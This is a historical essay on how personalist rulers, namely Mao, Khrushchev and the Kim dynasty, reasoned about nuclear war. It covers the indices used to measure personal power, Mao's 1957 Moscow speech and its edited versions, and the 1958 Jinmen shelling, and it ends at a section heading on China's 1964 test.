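# Personalist nuclear decision-making under Mao, Khrushchev and the Kim dynasty

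## Personalist rule and how the three cases fit it

Personalist rule is a form of dictatorship in which one leader dominates decisions and no party, army or council can reliably overrule or remove him. Under institutionalized rule, a party, army, cabinet or legislature can constrain or dismiss the leader. If a personalist state has nuclear weapons, its leader may be able to threaten or launch a nuclear attack without anyone being able to stop him.

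Mao Zedong led China from 1949 to 1976, Nikita Khrushchev led the Soviet Union from 1953 to 1964, and three generations of the Kim family have ruled North Korea since 1948. All of them worried foreign governments, and historians still argue over how they reasoned about nuclear weapons and whether their conduct matched their words. The answers also bear on the newer question of how autocratic rulers will treat the risk of an AI catastrophe, meaning mass death or lasting loss of human control caused by AI.

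The label "personalist" fits the three cases unevenly. Mao died in office, the Kims have twice passed power from father to son, and Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in 1964. How far each leader counts as personalist depends on what scholars measure.

### Measuring personal power

Much of this research builds on the work of the political scientist Barbara Geddes, who reserves the term "personalist" for regimes where one individual dominates the state and the army and any parties have little independent power. Way and Weeks (2012), in *Making it Personal*, a study of which states seek the bomb, add that such a regime may still have a highly developed bureaucracy, as Stalin's Soviet Union did. This matters because building a bomb takes laboratories, reactors and years of steady administration. Narang and Sagan (2022), in *The Fragile Balance of Terror*, describe a "personalist paradox" in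 which such rulers are more likely to want nuclear weapons and to start secret programs, but less likely to finish them, because they have weakened the institutions that could do the work. Of the exceptions, North Korea worries them most.

Geddes originally sorted whole regimes into types, but newer work scores each regime year by year. Song and Wright, in *The North Korean Autocracy in Comparative Perspective* (2018), built an index from ten yes-or-no questions, using data on dictatorships from 1946 to 2010.

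| Dimension | Questions |
|---|---|
| Leader | Did the leader come from the previous leader's family or inner circle? Does high office depend on loyalty to him, and does he give it to relatives? |
| Party | Did he create a new support party after taking power? Does he control appointments to its executive committee? Is that committee absent or a rubber stamp? Does he rule by plebiscite? |
| Military | Does he personally control the security apparatus? Does he promote loyalists or officers from his own group, or force many others to retire? Has he created a paramilitary force or guard loyal to himself? Does he jail or kill officers from other groups without a fair trial? |

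Song and Wright combine the answers by principal components analysis, which finds the weighted sum of the items that captures as much of their joint variation as possible. Four items correlate most strongly with the index: loyalty as a condition of high office, control of appointments to the party executive, a rubber-stamp executive, and personal control of the security apparatus. The index captures only 30 percent of the variation in the ten items, so the marks of personal power do not always occur together.

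North Korea's score rose as Kim Il-sung took control first of the security apparatus and then of the party. Kim, whom the Soviet occupiers installed, began with a divided party and a new army, and he filled most senior security posts with men from his own guerrilla faction. In December 1950, during the Korean War, he dismissed Mu Chong, the leading general of a rival faction with ties to China, and by 1955 he controlled the security apparatus. In 1956 members of two rival factions, encouraged by Khrushchev's denunciation of Stalin, tried to unseat him and failed. Moscow and Beijing sent a joint delegation to make him reinstate the men he had ousted, but Mao warned the Soviet envoy against toppling Kim. By 1961 the rival factions held less than a tenth of the seats on the Central Committee, and by 1968, according to Song and Wright, the party was a rubber stamp. The score then stayed high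 for the rest of Kim's life and gained one more item when his son succeeded him.

Mao's score rose sharply during the Cultural Revolution, the campaign against the party establishment that he launched in 1966, and fell back in the early 1970s as the party recovered. A party congress in 1973 restored a group of vice-chairmen, which in Song and Wright's reading took away Mao's power to choose a successor alone. After he died in 1976, members of the Politburo arrested his wife and her allies. At their peaks, both China and North Korea scored far above the average dictatorship, while communist Vietnam never rose above that average. Mao's personal power reached its height only after he had made his best-known remarks about nuclear war in the 1950s and China had tested its first bomb in 1964.

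The coding rule makes the index better at registering gains in a leader's personal power than losses. Coders find the first year in which a leader does something on the list, such as purging officers, and then count that item as met for as long as he stays in power. A leader who purged his generals once and later came to depend on them would still be counted as meeting that item.

Other measures can give different answers. Xavier Márquez, in *An index of personal power*, distinguishes measures of the constraints on an executive, measures of how long individual leaders hold office, and overall judgments by specialists. He found that the tenure measures correlate poorly with the constraint measures and with one another. Two of the tenure measures are not much use for judging Khrushchev. One takes each leader's share of the years since the regime began, squares it, and adds up the squares, so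 a regime with only one leader so far scores 1. On a rough count of six years for Lenin, 29 for Stalin and ten for Khrushchev, the Soviet Union of 1962 would score about 0.48, most of it from Stalin, who had died nine years earlier. The other averages turnover over the life of a regime and so gives Lenin, Stalin and Brezhnev identical scores.

### Where the codings put Mao, Khrushchev and the Kims

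Way and Weeks use eight questions similar to Song and Wright's. The questions come from Geddes's data, but their measure gives more weight than her typology to the leader's own power and less to the overall structure of the regime. They class Mao and Stalin as personalist dictators but not Khrushchev, while Geddes classes all three as single-party rulers. North Korea is harder to fit into fixed types, and Geddes classed it as a hybrid of single-party and personalist rule. Song and Wright's yearly scores show it as more consistently personalist than China or Vietnam. Their data end in 2010, the year before Kim Jong-un took power, so his classification depends on the judgment of scholars such as Narang and Sagan, who call him a personalist dictator.

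Khrushchev is the disputed case. Way and Weeks cite his fall as an example of how party elites can remove a leader where the party still works as an institution. Joseph Torigian, who has written on the power struggles after Stalin and Mao, is more sceptical. In 1957 a majority of the Presidium, the Soviet Communist Party's top decision-making body, tried to remove Khrushchev, accusing him of building a new dictatorship. In an interview, Democracy Paradox's *Deng Xiaoping is Not Who You Think He is* (2023), Torigian said the evidence supports the accusation. Khrushchev defeated them by giving the defence minister, Marshal Zhukov, secret-police files on their part in Stalin's crimes. Zhukov summoned an emergency meeting of the larger Central Committee and opened it with accusations from the files.

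In that episode, Khrushchev defeated a majority of his own Presidium, but he needed the support of the army, the secret police and a party assembly to do it. Seven years later, he no longer had enough of that support to stay in power. Torigian places him in the same family of strong leaders as Stalin and Mao, but not on their level. A yes-or-no coding of personalist rule hides the fact that Khrushchev was stronger than the phrase "collective leadership" suggests but could still be removed.

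The codings also bear on a well-known warning in *Foreign Affairs* about the rise of personalist dictators who have or could get the bomb. Sagan (2018) wrote that the world had faced this danger "only once before", under Stalin between 1949 and 1953. Mecklin (2018), in *Does "Foreign Affairs" matter?*, quoted the line with approval as editor of the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. The claim leaves out Mao, who had nuclear weapons from 1964 until his death in 1976. The omission is hard to justify under either coding scheme, because Way and Weeks count both Stalin and Mao as personalist and Geddes counts neither. Weeks also named Mao alongside Stalin, Hitler and Saddam Hussein when she described unchecked rulers to *On Wisconsin*, a university alumni magazine. Even if Mao's power was at its fullest for only part of his nuclear-armed years, that part included the turmoil of the Cultural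 Revolution.

Including Mao again doubles the number of past cases from one to two, a large change for anyone using history to learn how personalist rulers behave with nuclear weapons.

Khrushchev's coding matters even more. He was the one leader whose colleagues could remove him, yet in 1962 he secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba, the largest nuclear gamble that any of these men took. Narang and Sagan suggest that personalist regimes may be more likely to use nuclear weapons through accident, poor decisions or emotion. Way and Weeks find that such regimes are more likely to seek the weapons in the first place. Neither claim predicts that the largest gamble would come from a leader whose colleagues could remove him. Khrushchev may have had more to gamble with, since his arsenal was far larger than any that Mao or the Kims had. The power to dismiss a leader may also do little to restrain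 him beforehand, as the Presidium did not act against Khrushchev until two years after Cuba. Or Torigian may be right that Khrushchev was closer to a dictator than the codings allow. There are too few cases to test these explanations statistically, so the evidence has to come mainly from the record of the decisions themselves.

The question has some urgency because personalist regimes became more common in recent decades. They made up 23 percent of all autocracies in 1988 and 40 percent in 2010, according to the Washington research institute CNAS (2021).

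### Timeline and basic terms

| State | Leaders | First nuclear test |
|---|---|---|
| Soviet Union | Joseph Stalin, to March 1953; Nikita Khrushchev, party leader September 1953 to October 1964 | August 1949, under Stalin |
| China | Mao Zedong, October 1949 to September 1976 | October 1964, under Mao |
| North Korea | Kim Il-sung, 1948 to 1994; Kim Jong-il, 1994 to 2011; Kim Jong-un, since December 2011 | October 2006, under Kim Jong-il |

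Khrushchev inherited nuclear weapons developed under Stalin. Mao had none for his first fifteen years in power, when he faced an American arsenal and relied uneasily on Soviet protection. China's first nuclear test came two days after Khrushchev's fall. Kim Il-sung died twelve years before North Korea's first test. These rulers therefore spoke about nuclear war from very different positions, and a remark about surviving one has a different meaning when the speaker has no nuclear weapons to start it.

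Deterrence means preventing an attack by threatening a response that would harm the attacker more than the attack would benefit it. Against a nuclear opponent, the threat works only if some weapons would survive the opponent's first strike. Weapons that can survive an attack and strike back are called a retaliatory force, or second-strike capability. Narang and Sagan open their book with the American strategist Albert Wohlstetter, who argued in 1958 that deterrence required more than both sides having the bomb, as many people then assumed, and that a secure force would take great effort and expense. He also recognized that keeping weapons dispersed, mobile and on alert, as he advised, makes them harder to destroy but raises the risk of an accident or an unintended war.

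First use means using nuclear weapons before the opponent has used them. In a crisis, a state with a small arsenal may feel pressure to use its weapons first, for fear of losing them all in a surprise attack. Narang and Sagan describe Cold War China as content with a minimal retaliatory force and North Korea as reliant on the threat of first use for its everyday security. A tactical nuclear weapon is a shorter-range weapon meant for use against forces on or near a battlefield, rather than against distant cities or missile bases.

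Brinkmanship means deliberately raising a shared risk of war so that the opponent gives way first. A leader can practise it without wanting a war, but the other side must believe that events might get out of everyone's control, and must fear that more than he does.

Launch authority is the right, and the practical ability, to order the use of nuclear weapons. Someone may have only one of these, such as a ruler with full legal power but no working line to his missiles, or a field officer with a working warhead but no permission to fire it. None of Song and Wright's ten questions concerns launch authority, so a high score for personal power does not by itself establish who could have fired a weapon on a given day.

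### The evidence and its biases

Public speeches are the most plentiful evidence and the easiest to misread. A ruler engaged in brinkmanship gains by sounding willing to fight, and one who wants aid or a treaty gains by sounding reasonable. Because of these incentives, speeches are a good guide to the impression a ruler hoped to make but not to what he believed.

Even in private, leaders were usually speaking for an audience. Much of the surviving record of private talk comes from meetings with foreign guests and allies, whom the speaker wanted to impress, reassure or shame, and it often reaches historians through an interpreter and the other side's note-taker. Talk among colleagues is also distorted when they fear the leader. Torigian told Democracy Paradox that the main political problem for Mao's subordinates was to get their relationship with him right while guessing at what he was thinking.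 Subordinates in that position tend to say what they think the leader wants to hear.

Historians prize meeting notes because they are the sources closest to the decisions. But the notes are short, the note-taker chose what to write down, and they don't show whether an official who stayed silent agreed, disagreed or was afraid. Memoirs explain motives that notes leave out, but memoirists write knowing how events turned out. Khrushchev dictated his memoirs after his fall from power, when he had a reputation to defend.

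Official party histories deserve special caution because the winners of power struggles wrote them. Torigian gives the example of Deng Xiaoping, who won power after Mao's death and told the party that his rival Hua Guofeng had opposed reform. Western scholars largely accepted this account, but Torigian thinks newer evidence contradicts it. In 1957, Khrushchev similarly portrayed the men who accused him of dictatorship as the real Stalinists.

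North Korea's ruler can ignore or rewrite the country's published laws on nuclear weapons because no court or parliament can check him. The laws look firmer than speeches, but their drafters wrote them partly for foreign readers.

Statistics reduce the risk of relying too heavily on a few striking cases, but they rest on judgments like those described above, such as whether a politburo was a rubber stamp. Even the dates are disputed. Way and Weeks ran their analysis on two lists of nuclear programs because the lists differ. One dates the start of South Africa's program to 1971 and the other to 1974, and only one counts Egypt and Libya as having pursued the bomb.

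The surviving record is also uneven. Most of what historians know about the 1956 plot against Kim Il-sung comes from declassified Soviet documents, and Song and Wright note that the corresponding Chinese documents are unavailable. Almost no records are available from inside the Kims' government. Historians know that Khrushchev's colleagues argued with him partly because somebody kept notes and an archive later opened, so the absence of such arguments from the North Korean record is weak evidence that none took place.

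## What Mao said about surviving a nuclear war

Mao made his best-known remarks about nuclear war between 1946 and 1957, when the United States had the bomb and China did not. The most notorious came in Moscow in 1957, when he told a meeting of communist parties that the death of half of humanity would not be so bad. In 1963, Soviet leaders used the remark to argue that Mao and his colleagues would accept a nuclear war for the sake of socialism. The Chinese government replied that he had only been refusing to give in to American threats.

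### Paper tigers and atom bombs, 1946 to 1955

The phrase "paper tiger" goes back to an interview Mao gave the American journalist Anna Louise Strong in 1946 at Yenan, his base in north-west China. The Nationalist leader Chiang Kai-shek had just begun an offensive with more than four million regular troops against 900,000 communist guerrillas. Mao recalled in *All Reactionaries Are Paper Tigers* (1957), a published excerpt from his Moscow speech, that he had been worried. But he told Strong that all seemingly powerful reactionaries were paper tigers because they had lost touch with the people. Hitler and the tsar had fallen, he said, and the United States would fall too, even with the atom bomb.

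Mao paired the phrase "paper tiger" with a rule that communists should despise their enemies strategically but take them seriously tactically. He compared this to eating a banquet, which a diner can be sure of finishing but has to eat one mouthful at a time. Mao was thus predicting who would win a long struggle, without saying how much damage a bomb might do along the way.

In October 1954 Mao and the Indian prime minister, Jawaharlal Nehru, discussed the likelihood of another world war (*Minutes of Chairman Mao Zedong's Second Meeting with Nehru*, 1954, Wilson Center Digital Archive). Mao later gave two accounts of their disagreement over who would survive. In the 1957 speech, he claimed to have told Nehru that if half of humanity died, the other half would remain and the whole world would become socialist.

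Mao gave a milder account in January 1965, three months after China's first nuclear test. *Interview with Mao*, by the American journalist Edgar Snow, reports that Mao remembered saying many people would die but nobody could know how many. Nehru, who mentioned that he chaired India's Atomic Energy Commission, was sure that no one could survive. Mao replied that existing governments might disappear but others would replace them. Snow took no notes and was not allowed to quote Mao directly, so he wrote from memory, helped by a record that someone else in the room had kept. The two accounts differ on the number of deaths and on the triumph of socialism, but in both Mao expected humanity to survive and Nehru was gloomier.

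On 28 January 1955, with China and the United States in conflict over Taiwan, Mao received Finland's first ambassador to China, Carl-Johan Sundström. The official Chinese edition of Mao's works prints only the main points of their conversation, as *The Chinese People Cannot Be Cowed by the Atom Bomb* (1955). In it, Mao accused the Americans of contemplating an atomic war. He said China had two principles: it did not want war, and it would strike back if invaded. He argued that the Americans could not wipe out a nation of 600 million people with their "small stack of atom bombs". Even if the bombs blew up the earth, he added, that would hardly matter to the universe, "though it might be a major event for the solar system".

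Mao's joke about the solar system is hard to treat as an estimate, but the argument that followed was more definite. He told the ambassador that the First World War had destroyed the old order in Russia and the Second had brought communists to power in China and eastern Europe. A third, lasting perhaps eight or ten years, would eliminate the ruling classes of the United States and Britain. The sooner the "warmongers" started it, he said, the sooner they would disappear. Mao was warning the Americans that a war would destroy their own system, and he could expect the ambassador to report the warning home. But if he also believed that world wars helped his cause, he had less reason to fear one.

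### The Moscow speech of 18 November 1957

Between late August and early November 1957, the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental missile and launched the first two satellites. These successes sped up a quarrel over strategy between the Soviet Union and China, according to *The 1957 Moscow Conference and the Sino-Soviet Dispute* (1961), an article in *The China Quarterly*. Khrushchev described 1957 as a year of "outstanding victories". Mao went further and told delegates from 68 communist and workers' parties in Moscow that the world had reached a turning point and that the socialist "East Wind" was prevailing over the capitalist "West Wind".

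The fullest record of what he said is a Russian translation in the Soviet archives, which the historian Sergey Radchenko translated into English as Mao's *Excerpt from the Unedited Translation of Mao Zedong's Speech* (1957). Much of the speech concerns steel. Mao told the delegates that Roosevelt and Churchill had 70 million tons of it, yet had to ask for help from Stalin, who had only nine million left. He also said that a few words from Moscow had been enough to stop the British and French attack on Egypt in 1956. He concluded that people's attitude mattered more than the amount of steel.

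Mao then called for fifteen years of peace. In that time, he expected the Soviet Union to overtake the United States economically and China to overtake Britain, after which nobody would dare to fight them. But both sides were "playing" with atomic and hydrogen bombs, he said, so communists also had to consider the worst case. The Chinese Politburo had met several times to discuss what would happen if war came at once. He told the delegates that China had only grenades and that the bomb was in the hands of its "elder brother", the Soviet Union.

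Mao then estimated that a future war might kill a third of the world's 2,700 million people, or 900 million, and he thought even this figure was too low if atomic bombs were really dropped. "Of course, this is very scary," he went on, but even losing half, or 1,350 million people, "would not be that bad".

Mao's first reason was that the communists did not want the war and the imperialists would be forcing it on them. His second, which came from his argument with Nehru, was that the surviving half of humanity would live under socialism and the population would recover within fifty or a hundred years. He said that if war came, China would stop building up its economy, test its strength against the enemy, and resume construction afterwards. He ended by saying that it did no harm to fear war every day, and that he might pass some of this apprehension on to his listeners.

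Mao does not propose starting a war in the passage. His economic plans needed years of peace, and he took the question to the Politburo several times, which suggests he had some sense of the danger. But the way he weighed the deaths is disturbing. If the imperialists started the war, they would bear the blame, but that would not make 1,350 million deaths any less bad. Only in his second reason does he offer something to outweigh the deaths, the victory of socialism. Mao was also talking about a war in which the Soviet Union would supply the nuclear weapons and be an obvious target for American ones.

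The exact wording is not very reliable, because Mao's Chinese was translated into Russian and then into English. The record also gives British steel production as two million tons, which Radchenko marks as an apparent error. The Soviet government published its own English version of the passage in September 1963, and one sentence differs in meaning. Mao thinks the whole world will suffer if half of humanity or more dies in Radchenko's version, while in the Soviet one he predicts that half or more will die. The versions match on the figures, the remark that half would not be so bad and the argument with Nehru.

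### What the published Chinese text changed

The Chinese authorities first released only part of the speech. The New China News Agency issued an excerpt on 31 October 1958, and *Peking Review* (1958), a magazine for foreign readers, announced a collection of Mao's "paper tiger" remarks a few days later. The excerpt in Mao's official works includes the paper tigers and the banquet but nothing about how many people would die. Mao edited another version for publication, *Remarks at Meeting for Representatives of Communist and Workers' Parties* (1957), which appears in a collection printed in Wuhan for internal circulation in 1968.

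The Chinese government quoted the casualty passage in a statement of 1 September 1963. Three weeks later, the Soviet Government's *A Reply to Peking* (1963) accused the Chinese of printing a "corrected version" and compared parts of it with the minutes of the meeting. *Time*'s *Instant Wisdom*, a selection of Mao's sayings, gives a longer form of the main sentence, including the words about the population recovering.

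| Subject | Unedited Soviet translation | Published Chinese version |
|---|---|---|
| Death of half of humanity | It "would not be that bad" | It would happen "if the worst came to the worst" |
| Recovery of the population | Half a century or a whole century | "A number of years" |
| China's economic construction | Not yet fully under way; China would stop it, try its strength and return to it later | China wants peace but would clench its teeth, postpone construction and resume it after the war |

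The changes make Mao sound more reluctant. The published version drops the call for "a trial of strength", as the Soviet officials translated it, and describes the war as something to endure with clenched teeth. But Mao had also asked for peace and told his listeners to consider the worst case in the unedited speech, a little before the sentence about half of humanity. The published version moves these qualifications closer to the figures. It also keeps the claim that the other half would survive in a socialist world, so the Chinese government was still defending the main argument in 1963.

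The Soviet officials quoted Mao selectively too. Their long extract starts just after his call for fifteen years of peace, with the estimate of deaths. They argued that the phrase "trial of strength" showed a preference for settling the conflict with capitalism by arms, but in their own translation Mao was describing what China would do if the imperialists forced a war on it.

### From the conference hall to the public quarrel

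It is hard to tell how the delegates took the passage. The record notes laughter at some of Mao's jokes, including one about the Americans failing to launch even a potato into space, but no reaction to the talk of mass death. At the same conference, Mao also signed a Peace Manifesto calling for a ban on making and using nuclear weapons.

The smaller parties had good reason to be alarmed, since half of humanity could survive a nuclear war even if their countries were wiped out. In a later document, the Soviet Government reported that a Czechoslovak journalist had told Tao Chu, a member of the Chinese Central Committee, that a nuclear war might kill all 13 million people in Czechoslovakia. Tao replied that small socialist countries would have to put the interests of the whole camp before their own. The Soviet Government also reported that when Palmiro Togliatti, the Italian communist leader,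 feared such a war would destroy all of Italy, a Chinese official dismissed the concern by saying that other peoples would remain. Both stories come from a government that wanted to turn other parties against China, and the second does not name the official.

Mao kept using the paper tiger image at home. In May 1958, he told Chinese delegates it was a pity there was only one American imperialism, because even ten would not bother China (*Speeches at the Second Session of the Eighth Party Congress*, 1958). In April 1960, the Chinese party published *Long Live Leninism!*, a collection of articles that predicted the victorious peoples would build a civilization "a thousand times higher" on the ruins of imperialism. This gave Soviet critics a printed text to cite alongside Mao's speech.

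The quarrel grew sharper after the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962. Chinese leaders accused Khrushchev of recklessness for sending missiles to Cuba and of surrender for removing them. Khrushchev mocked the paper tiger thesis by warning that the tiger had "nuclear teeth". The Chinese party journal *Red Flag* answered in March 1963 with a 100,000-word article, NZPA-Reuter reported in *China Defends Its 'Paper Tiger' Thesis*. The article argued that revolutionaries had to despise the enemy before they could dare to fight, and that critics who exaggerated the strength of imperialism were lowering people's spirits.

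On 14 July 1963, during talks between the Soviet and Chinese parties in Moscow, the CPSU Central Committee (1963), the leadership of the Soviet Communist Party, published an open letter in *Pravda*. The letter accused the Chinese leaders of treating the losses involved in destroying imperialism as secondary and of being willing to sacrifice hundreds of millions of people. The Committee also objected on Marxist grounds to the promise of a better world after the war. It argued that a bomb would kill workers along with capitalists, millions of them for every monopolist, and asked who would build the beautiful future if exploiters and exploited lay under the same ruins.

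The Chinese party newspaper, *People's Daily*, called the charge of bellicosity a slander on Mao. According to Taiwan Today, this was the first time the Chinese had openly accused Soviet leaders of trying to undermine him. By then the two governments were also arguing over the treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, which the Soviet Union had just agreed with the United States and Britain. The Chinese government called the treaty a betrayal, and defended the 1957 passage as part of that argument in a statement on 1 September. It said Mao had been answering people who thought that nuclear war would end humanity, and that the real question was whether to resist American nuclear blackmail or surrender to it.

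On 6 September Khrushchev met his foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, and other officials to discuss a draft reply to the Chinese. According to the notes published as *Comments of N.S. Khrushchev* (1963), he rejected the draft as petty abuse and compared such quarrels to merchants of rotten fish throwing mud at each other in front of their customers. He wanted his officials to show where China's claim that it did not want war conflicted with its policy. He told them the audience was the other communist parties.

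In its reply of 21 September, the Soviet government began by promising not to trade abuse for abuse, but went on to accuse the Chinese leaders of treachery and hypocrisy. It called any forecast of a nuclear war's death toll irresponsible, because weapons and events would decide the toll and no government would be in control. It argued that if the Chinese expected only half of humanity to die, they could conclude that a war was worth risking. But it also boasted that Soviet nuclear weapons could wipe any hostile state or coalition off the face of the earth.

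Each government accused the other of contempt for human life. The Chinese claimed Khrushchev had said that an organized militia was "cannon fodder" in the nuclear age, and concluded that he thought the world's three billion people worthless. In the Soviet version, he said that imperialist strategists now regarded army divisions as cannon fodder. By then, officials on both sides were searching old speeches for damaging lines.

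### Indifference, bluff or morale

In public, Soviet leaders said that Mao was sincerely indifferent to mass death. The evidence includes his remark that the death of half would not be so bad and his suggestion in 1955 that an early war would only hasten the enemy's end. Soviet officials also quoted a Chinese publication's claim that the revolution grows stronger as reactionaries kill more people, but that claim was about political terror, and the officials themselves extended it to nuclear war. If Mao was indifferent, we would expect him to have run large risks of war with the United States, ignored nuclear threats and pushed his Soviet ally towards a fight, even when the likely gains were small.

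Mao's request for fifteen years of peace does not fit this reading well. In 1965, Snow suggested that Mao would not exactly call nuclear war a good thing. Mao answered "certainly not" and added that anyone who had to fight should use only conventional weapons. This answer is weaker evidence than the request, because he was speaking to an American journalist soon after China's first nuclear test, when it suited him to sound reasonable.

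The Chinese government's defence supports a second reading, that Mao was bluffing to deny his enemy the power to intimidate him. A nuclear threat works when its target fears destruction more than it dislikes giving in. The leader of a state without the bomb cannot make a similar threat, but he can act as if the threat does not frighten him. If Mao was bluffing, we would expect him to have talked defiantly while avoiding war with the United States, tried hard to get a bomb and softened his language once he had one. The 1965 interview fits the last prediction. Mao told Snow that "paper tiger" had been a figure of speech and that of course the bomb could kill people. Yet he also repeated reports that mice, fish and birds were thriving on the Bikini islands after American nuclear tests there, and he would not disown any of his earlier statements.

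This reading fits the conversation with the Finnish ambassador better than the Moscow speech. A bluff is of little use unless the enemy hears it, and in Moscow Mao was speaking to fellow communists. The official excerpt later left out the casualty passage. Mao may have expected his words to leak from a meeting of 68 parties, but nothing in the speech shows that he did.

*Red Flag* offered a third explanation, based on ideology and morale. Mao had invented the image of the paper tiger when his own side was weak and worried, and in 1957 he was speaking to parties that, as he complained, still believed in American strength. China also depended on Soviet nuclear protection, which would be worth little if American threats frightened the Soviet leaders. If Mao was mainly trying to raise morale, one would expect him to have kept using such language with communist audiences even after China had the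 bomb, and to have urged other revolutionaries to stand firm. One would also expect him to have followed his own rule in practice and taken each particular enemy seriously.

A cautious record in crises would therefore count against indifference, but it would not show whether Mao was bluffing or encouraging his allies, since a leader doing either could avoid war. He may well have been doing both. He seems to have believed that humanity would survive, since he defended the idea to Nehru, to the delegates in Moscow and to Snow. Even if he cared about the dead, expecting half of humanity to survive could have made him more willing to take risks, because a miscalculation would have seemed less disastrous than if he had expected everyone to die.

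## What Mao did in nuclear crises and with China's own bomb

Mao took his largest risk against a nuclear power in October 1950, when he sent Chinese troops to fight the Americans in Korea. China had no bomb and could not count on Soviet protection. He made most of his remarks about nuclear war after that, and his actions in later crises help show whether he was indifferent to mass death or was bluffing and raising morale.

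### The decision to build a bomb, 1955

On 15 January 1955, Mao and other party leaders met the physicist Qian Sanqiang and the geologist Li Siguang, who brought a sample of Chinese uranium ore and a Geiger counter. John Lewis and Xue Litai, who reconstructed the meeting in *China Builds the Bomb* (1988), date China's decision to build nuclear weapons to that day. Mao had his defiant talk with the Finnish ambassador thirteen days later.

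The United States had made nuclear threats against China during the Korean War. In April 1956 Mao told the Politburo that China needed the bomb if it wanted to stop others from bullying it. He expected a great deal of Soviet help. The Soviet government promised him a sample weapon in October 1957 but withdrew the offer in June 1959. By 1961 China was in a famine, and some officials wanted to suspend the program to save money. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, who ran the program, and the foreign minister, Chen Yi, argued for continuing it, and Mao backed them.

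China also risked being attacked before its bomb was finished. In the early 1960s, American officials sounded out the Soviet government about a strike on China's nuclear program, without success, according to Gerson's *The Sino-Soviet Border Conflict* (2010), a study for the American research organization CNA.

Mao would hardly have spent so much on a bomb if he had thought nuclear threats were empty. His decision to build one supports the idea that he was bluffing before he had it. It is weaker evidence of how he weighed deaths, because a ruler indifferent to them might also have wanted the bomb.

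### The shelling of Jinmen, 1958

Jinmen, also called Quemoy or Kinmen, is a group of small islands within artillery range of the Chinese port of Xiamen. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists kept it when they fled to Taiwan in 1949. The United States had promised by treaty to defend Taiwan but had left unclear whether it would fight for islands so close to the Chinese coast.

In July 1958, after a revolution in Iraq, American troops landed in Lebanon and British troops in Jordan. Mao prepared to attack Jinmen but then hesitated. On 27 July, after a sleepless night, he wrote to his defence minister, Peng Dehuai, and another senior general, Huang Kecheng, telling them to wait and see how the situation developed (Mao, 1958, *Letter, Mao Zedong to Peng Dehuai and Huang Kecheng*). He admitted that he had often planned too quickly and sometimes miscalculated. He asked for their opinions and restated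 his principle of "fighting no battle we are not sure of winning".

The Politburo met at Beidaihe on 17 August, and the bombardment began on 23 August. Mao told the Politburo's Standing Committee that events in the Middle East were part of the reason, according to *Inside Story of the Decision Making during the Shelling of Jinmen* (Wu 1994). Wu ran the official news agency and attended the discussions. The historian Chen Jian puts more weight on domestic politics. He argues that Mao wanted a crisis that would rouse the public for the Great Leap Forward, his campaign to industrialize China and move its peasants into communes. Majalla's *The Second Taiwan Strait Crisis, Mao and the Middle East* follows Chen's account.

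Mao consulted his colleagues, but they probably could not have stopped him. According to a 2008 opinion article in the Taipei Times, he made the decision almost alone and controlled the army, diplomacy and propaganda. Khrushchev visited Beijing three weeks before the shelling began, but the historian Shen Zhihua, who has worked in both Chinese and Russian archives, concludes that Mao did not tell him about it. Mao thus risked a war that might draw in the Soviet Union, the ally whose nuclear weapons protected China, without consulting Khrushchev.

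He was far more careful about the Americans. According to the Taipei Times, he worried that the shells might kill American military advisers on the islands and considered warning Washington. When some in the party wanted to invade Jinmen, he answered that he had to think about the American reaction. In *Mao Zedong and the Taiwan Strait Crises*, the historian Xiaojia Hou argues from the memoirs of Chinese commanders that Mao never intended to invade in either of the two 1950s crises and was extremely cautious about provoking the United States.

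The limits became hard to keep in early September, when American warships began escorting Nationalist supply ships to Jinmen. Mao ordered his gunners to fire only at the Nationalist ships. General Ye Fei, who commanded the guns, recalled in his memoirs that he asked what to do if the Americans fired first and was told not to fire back without orders from Beijing. When the shelling started, the American ships turned away, leaving the Nationalist ships under fire.

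Mao had not expected the Americans to react so strongly. In early September he told a meeting of officials that he had never imagined a few shots at Jinmen would stir up such a storm. *New Light on Mao*, an article in *The China Quarterly*, finds his admissions of miscalculation surprisingly frank. The speeches come from collections that Mao's supporters compiled during the Cultural Revolution. Nobody can check the transcripts, but the compilers revered Mao and had little reason to invent admissions of error.

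Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet foreign minister, flew secretly to Beijing that September. Thirty years later, he wrote in his memoirs that Mao had proposed that if the Americans invaded China, the Chinese armies would retreat to draw the American troops deep inland, where the Soviet Union would destroy them with nuclear weapons. Gromyko remembered replying that Moscow would never agree. Chinese officials denied the story when it came out.

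The closest thing to a contemporary record is a letter that the Soviet leadership sent to Beijing on 27 September 1958. According to the letter, Zhou Enlai, the Chinese premier, told Gromyko that China would take the blows alone if the Americans used tactical nuclear weapons, and that the Soviet Union should join in only if they used larger ones. The Soviet leaders replied that they would not stand aside. This version contains no trap, and Gromyko may have turned a conversation about stages of escalation into something more sinister. The letter still suggests that Chinese leaders had discussed absorbing nuclear strikes on their own soil. But Zhou was offering to keep the Soviet Union out of a war, whereas one might expect an indifferent Mao to drag it in. The offer also made it harder for Khrushchev to demand a say.

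Mao kept close control of the fighting. On 13 September he sent instructions on how to aim the guns by day for shelling at night, and told his diplomats to test the Americans at talks in Warsaw without revealing their full position. On 5 October he stopped the shelling. He ordered his forces not to return fire even if the enemy bombed them, and his aircraft not to fly beyond the coast. A week later, an order in the name of Peng (1958) extended the halt by two weeks.

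There are two explanations for why he stopped. The Taipei Times article credits American force. The United States had sent an aircraft carrier, given the Nationalists better guns and missiles, and broken the blockade. Zhou (1958), in *Premier Zhou Enlai's Report on the Current Situation of Conflict*, told party workers in November that it was better to leave Jinmen in Nationalist hands. He said the American government wanted Chiang to abandon the islands, which would have separated Taiwan from the mainland and made it easier to treat them as two countries. As long as Chiang stayed, Zhou argued, China held the United States in a "noose".

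China shelled Jinmen on odd days and left it alone on even days. Zhou said the army gave Chiang notice to reduce his losses, and that commanders at the front were baffled. In his *Letter, Mao Zedong to Zhou Enlai, Chen Yi, Huang Kecheng* (1958) of 2 November, Mao proposed firing at least 10,000 shells the next day to help the Democrats in the American elections.

Zhou's account fits the odd-day shelling, which only makes sense if Mao had decided that he did not want the islands yet. It also sounds like a justification after the fact, since Mao could hardly tell the party that his blockade had failed. Zhou also told his audience that a war over the islands could have become a world war. He was speaking at a session for studying Mao's writings on paper tigers, and he acknowledged that many people in China and other socialist countries doubted that the United States was one. Mao and Zhou were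 still using the phrase to raise morale while the army deliberately avoided hitting American ships.

### The 1964 test, the pledge and the small arsenal

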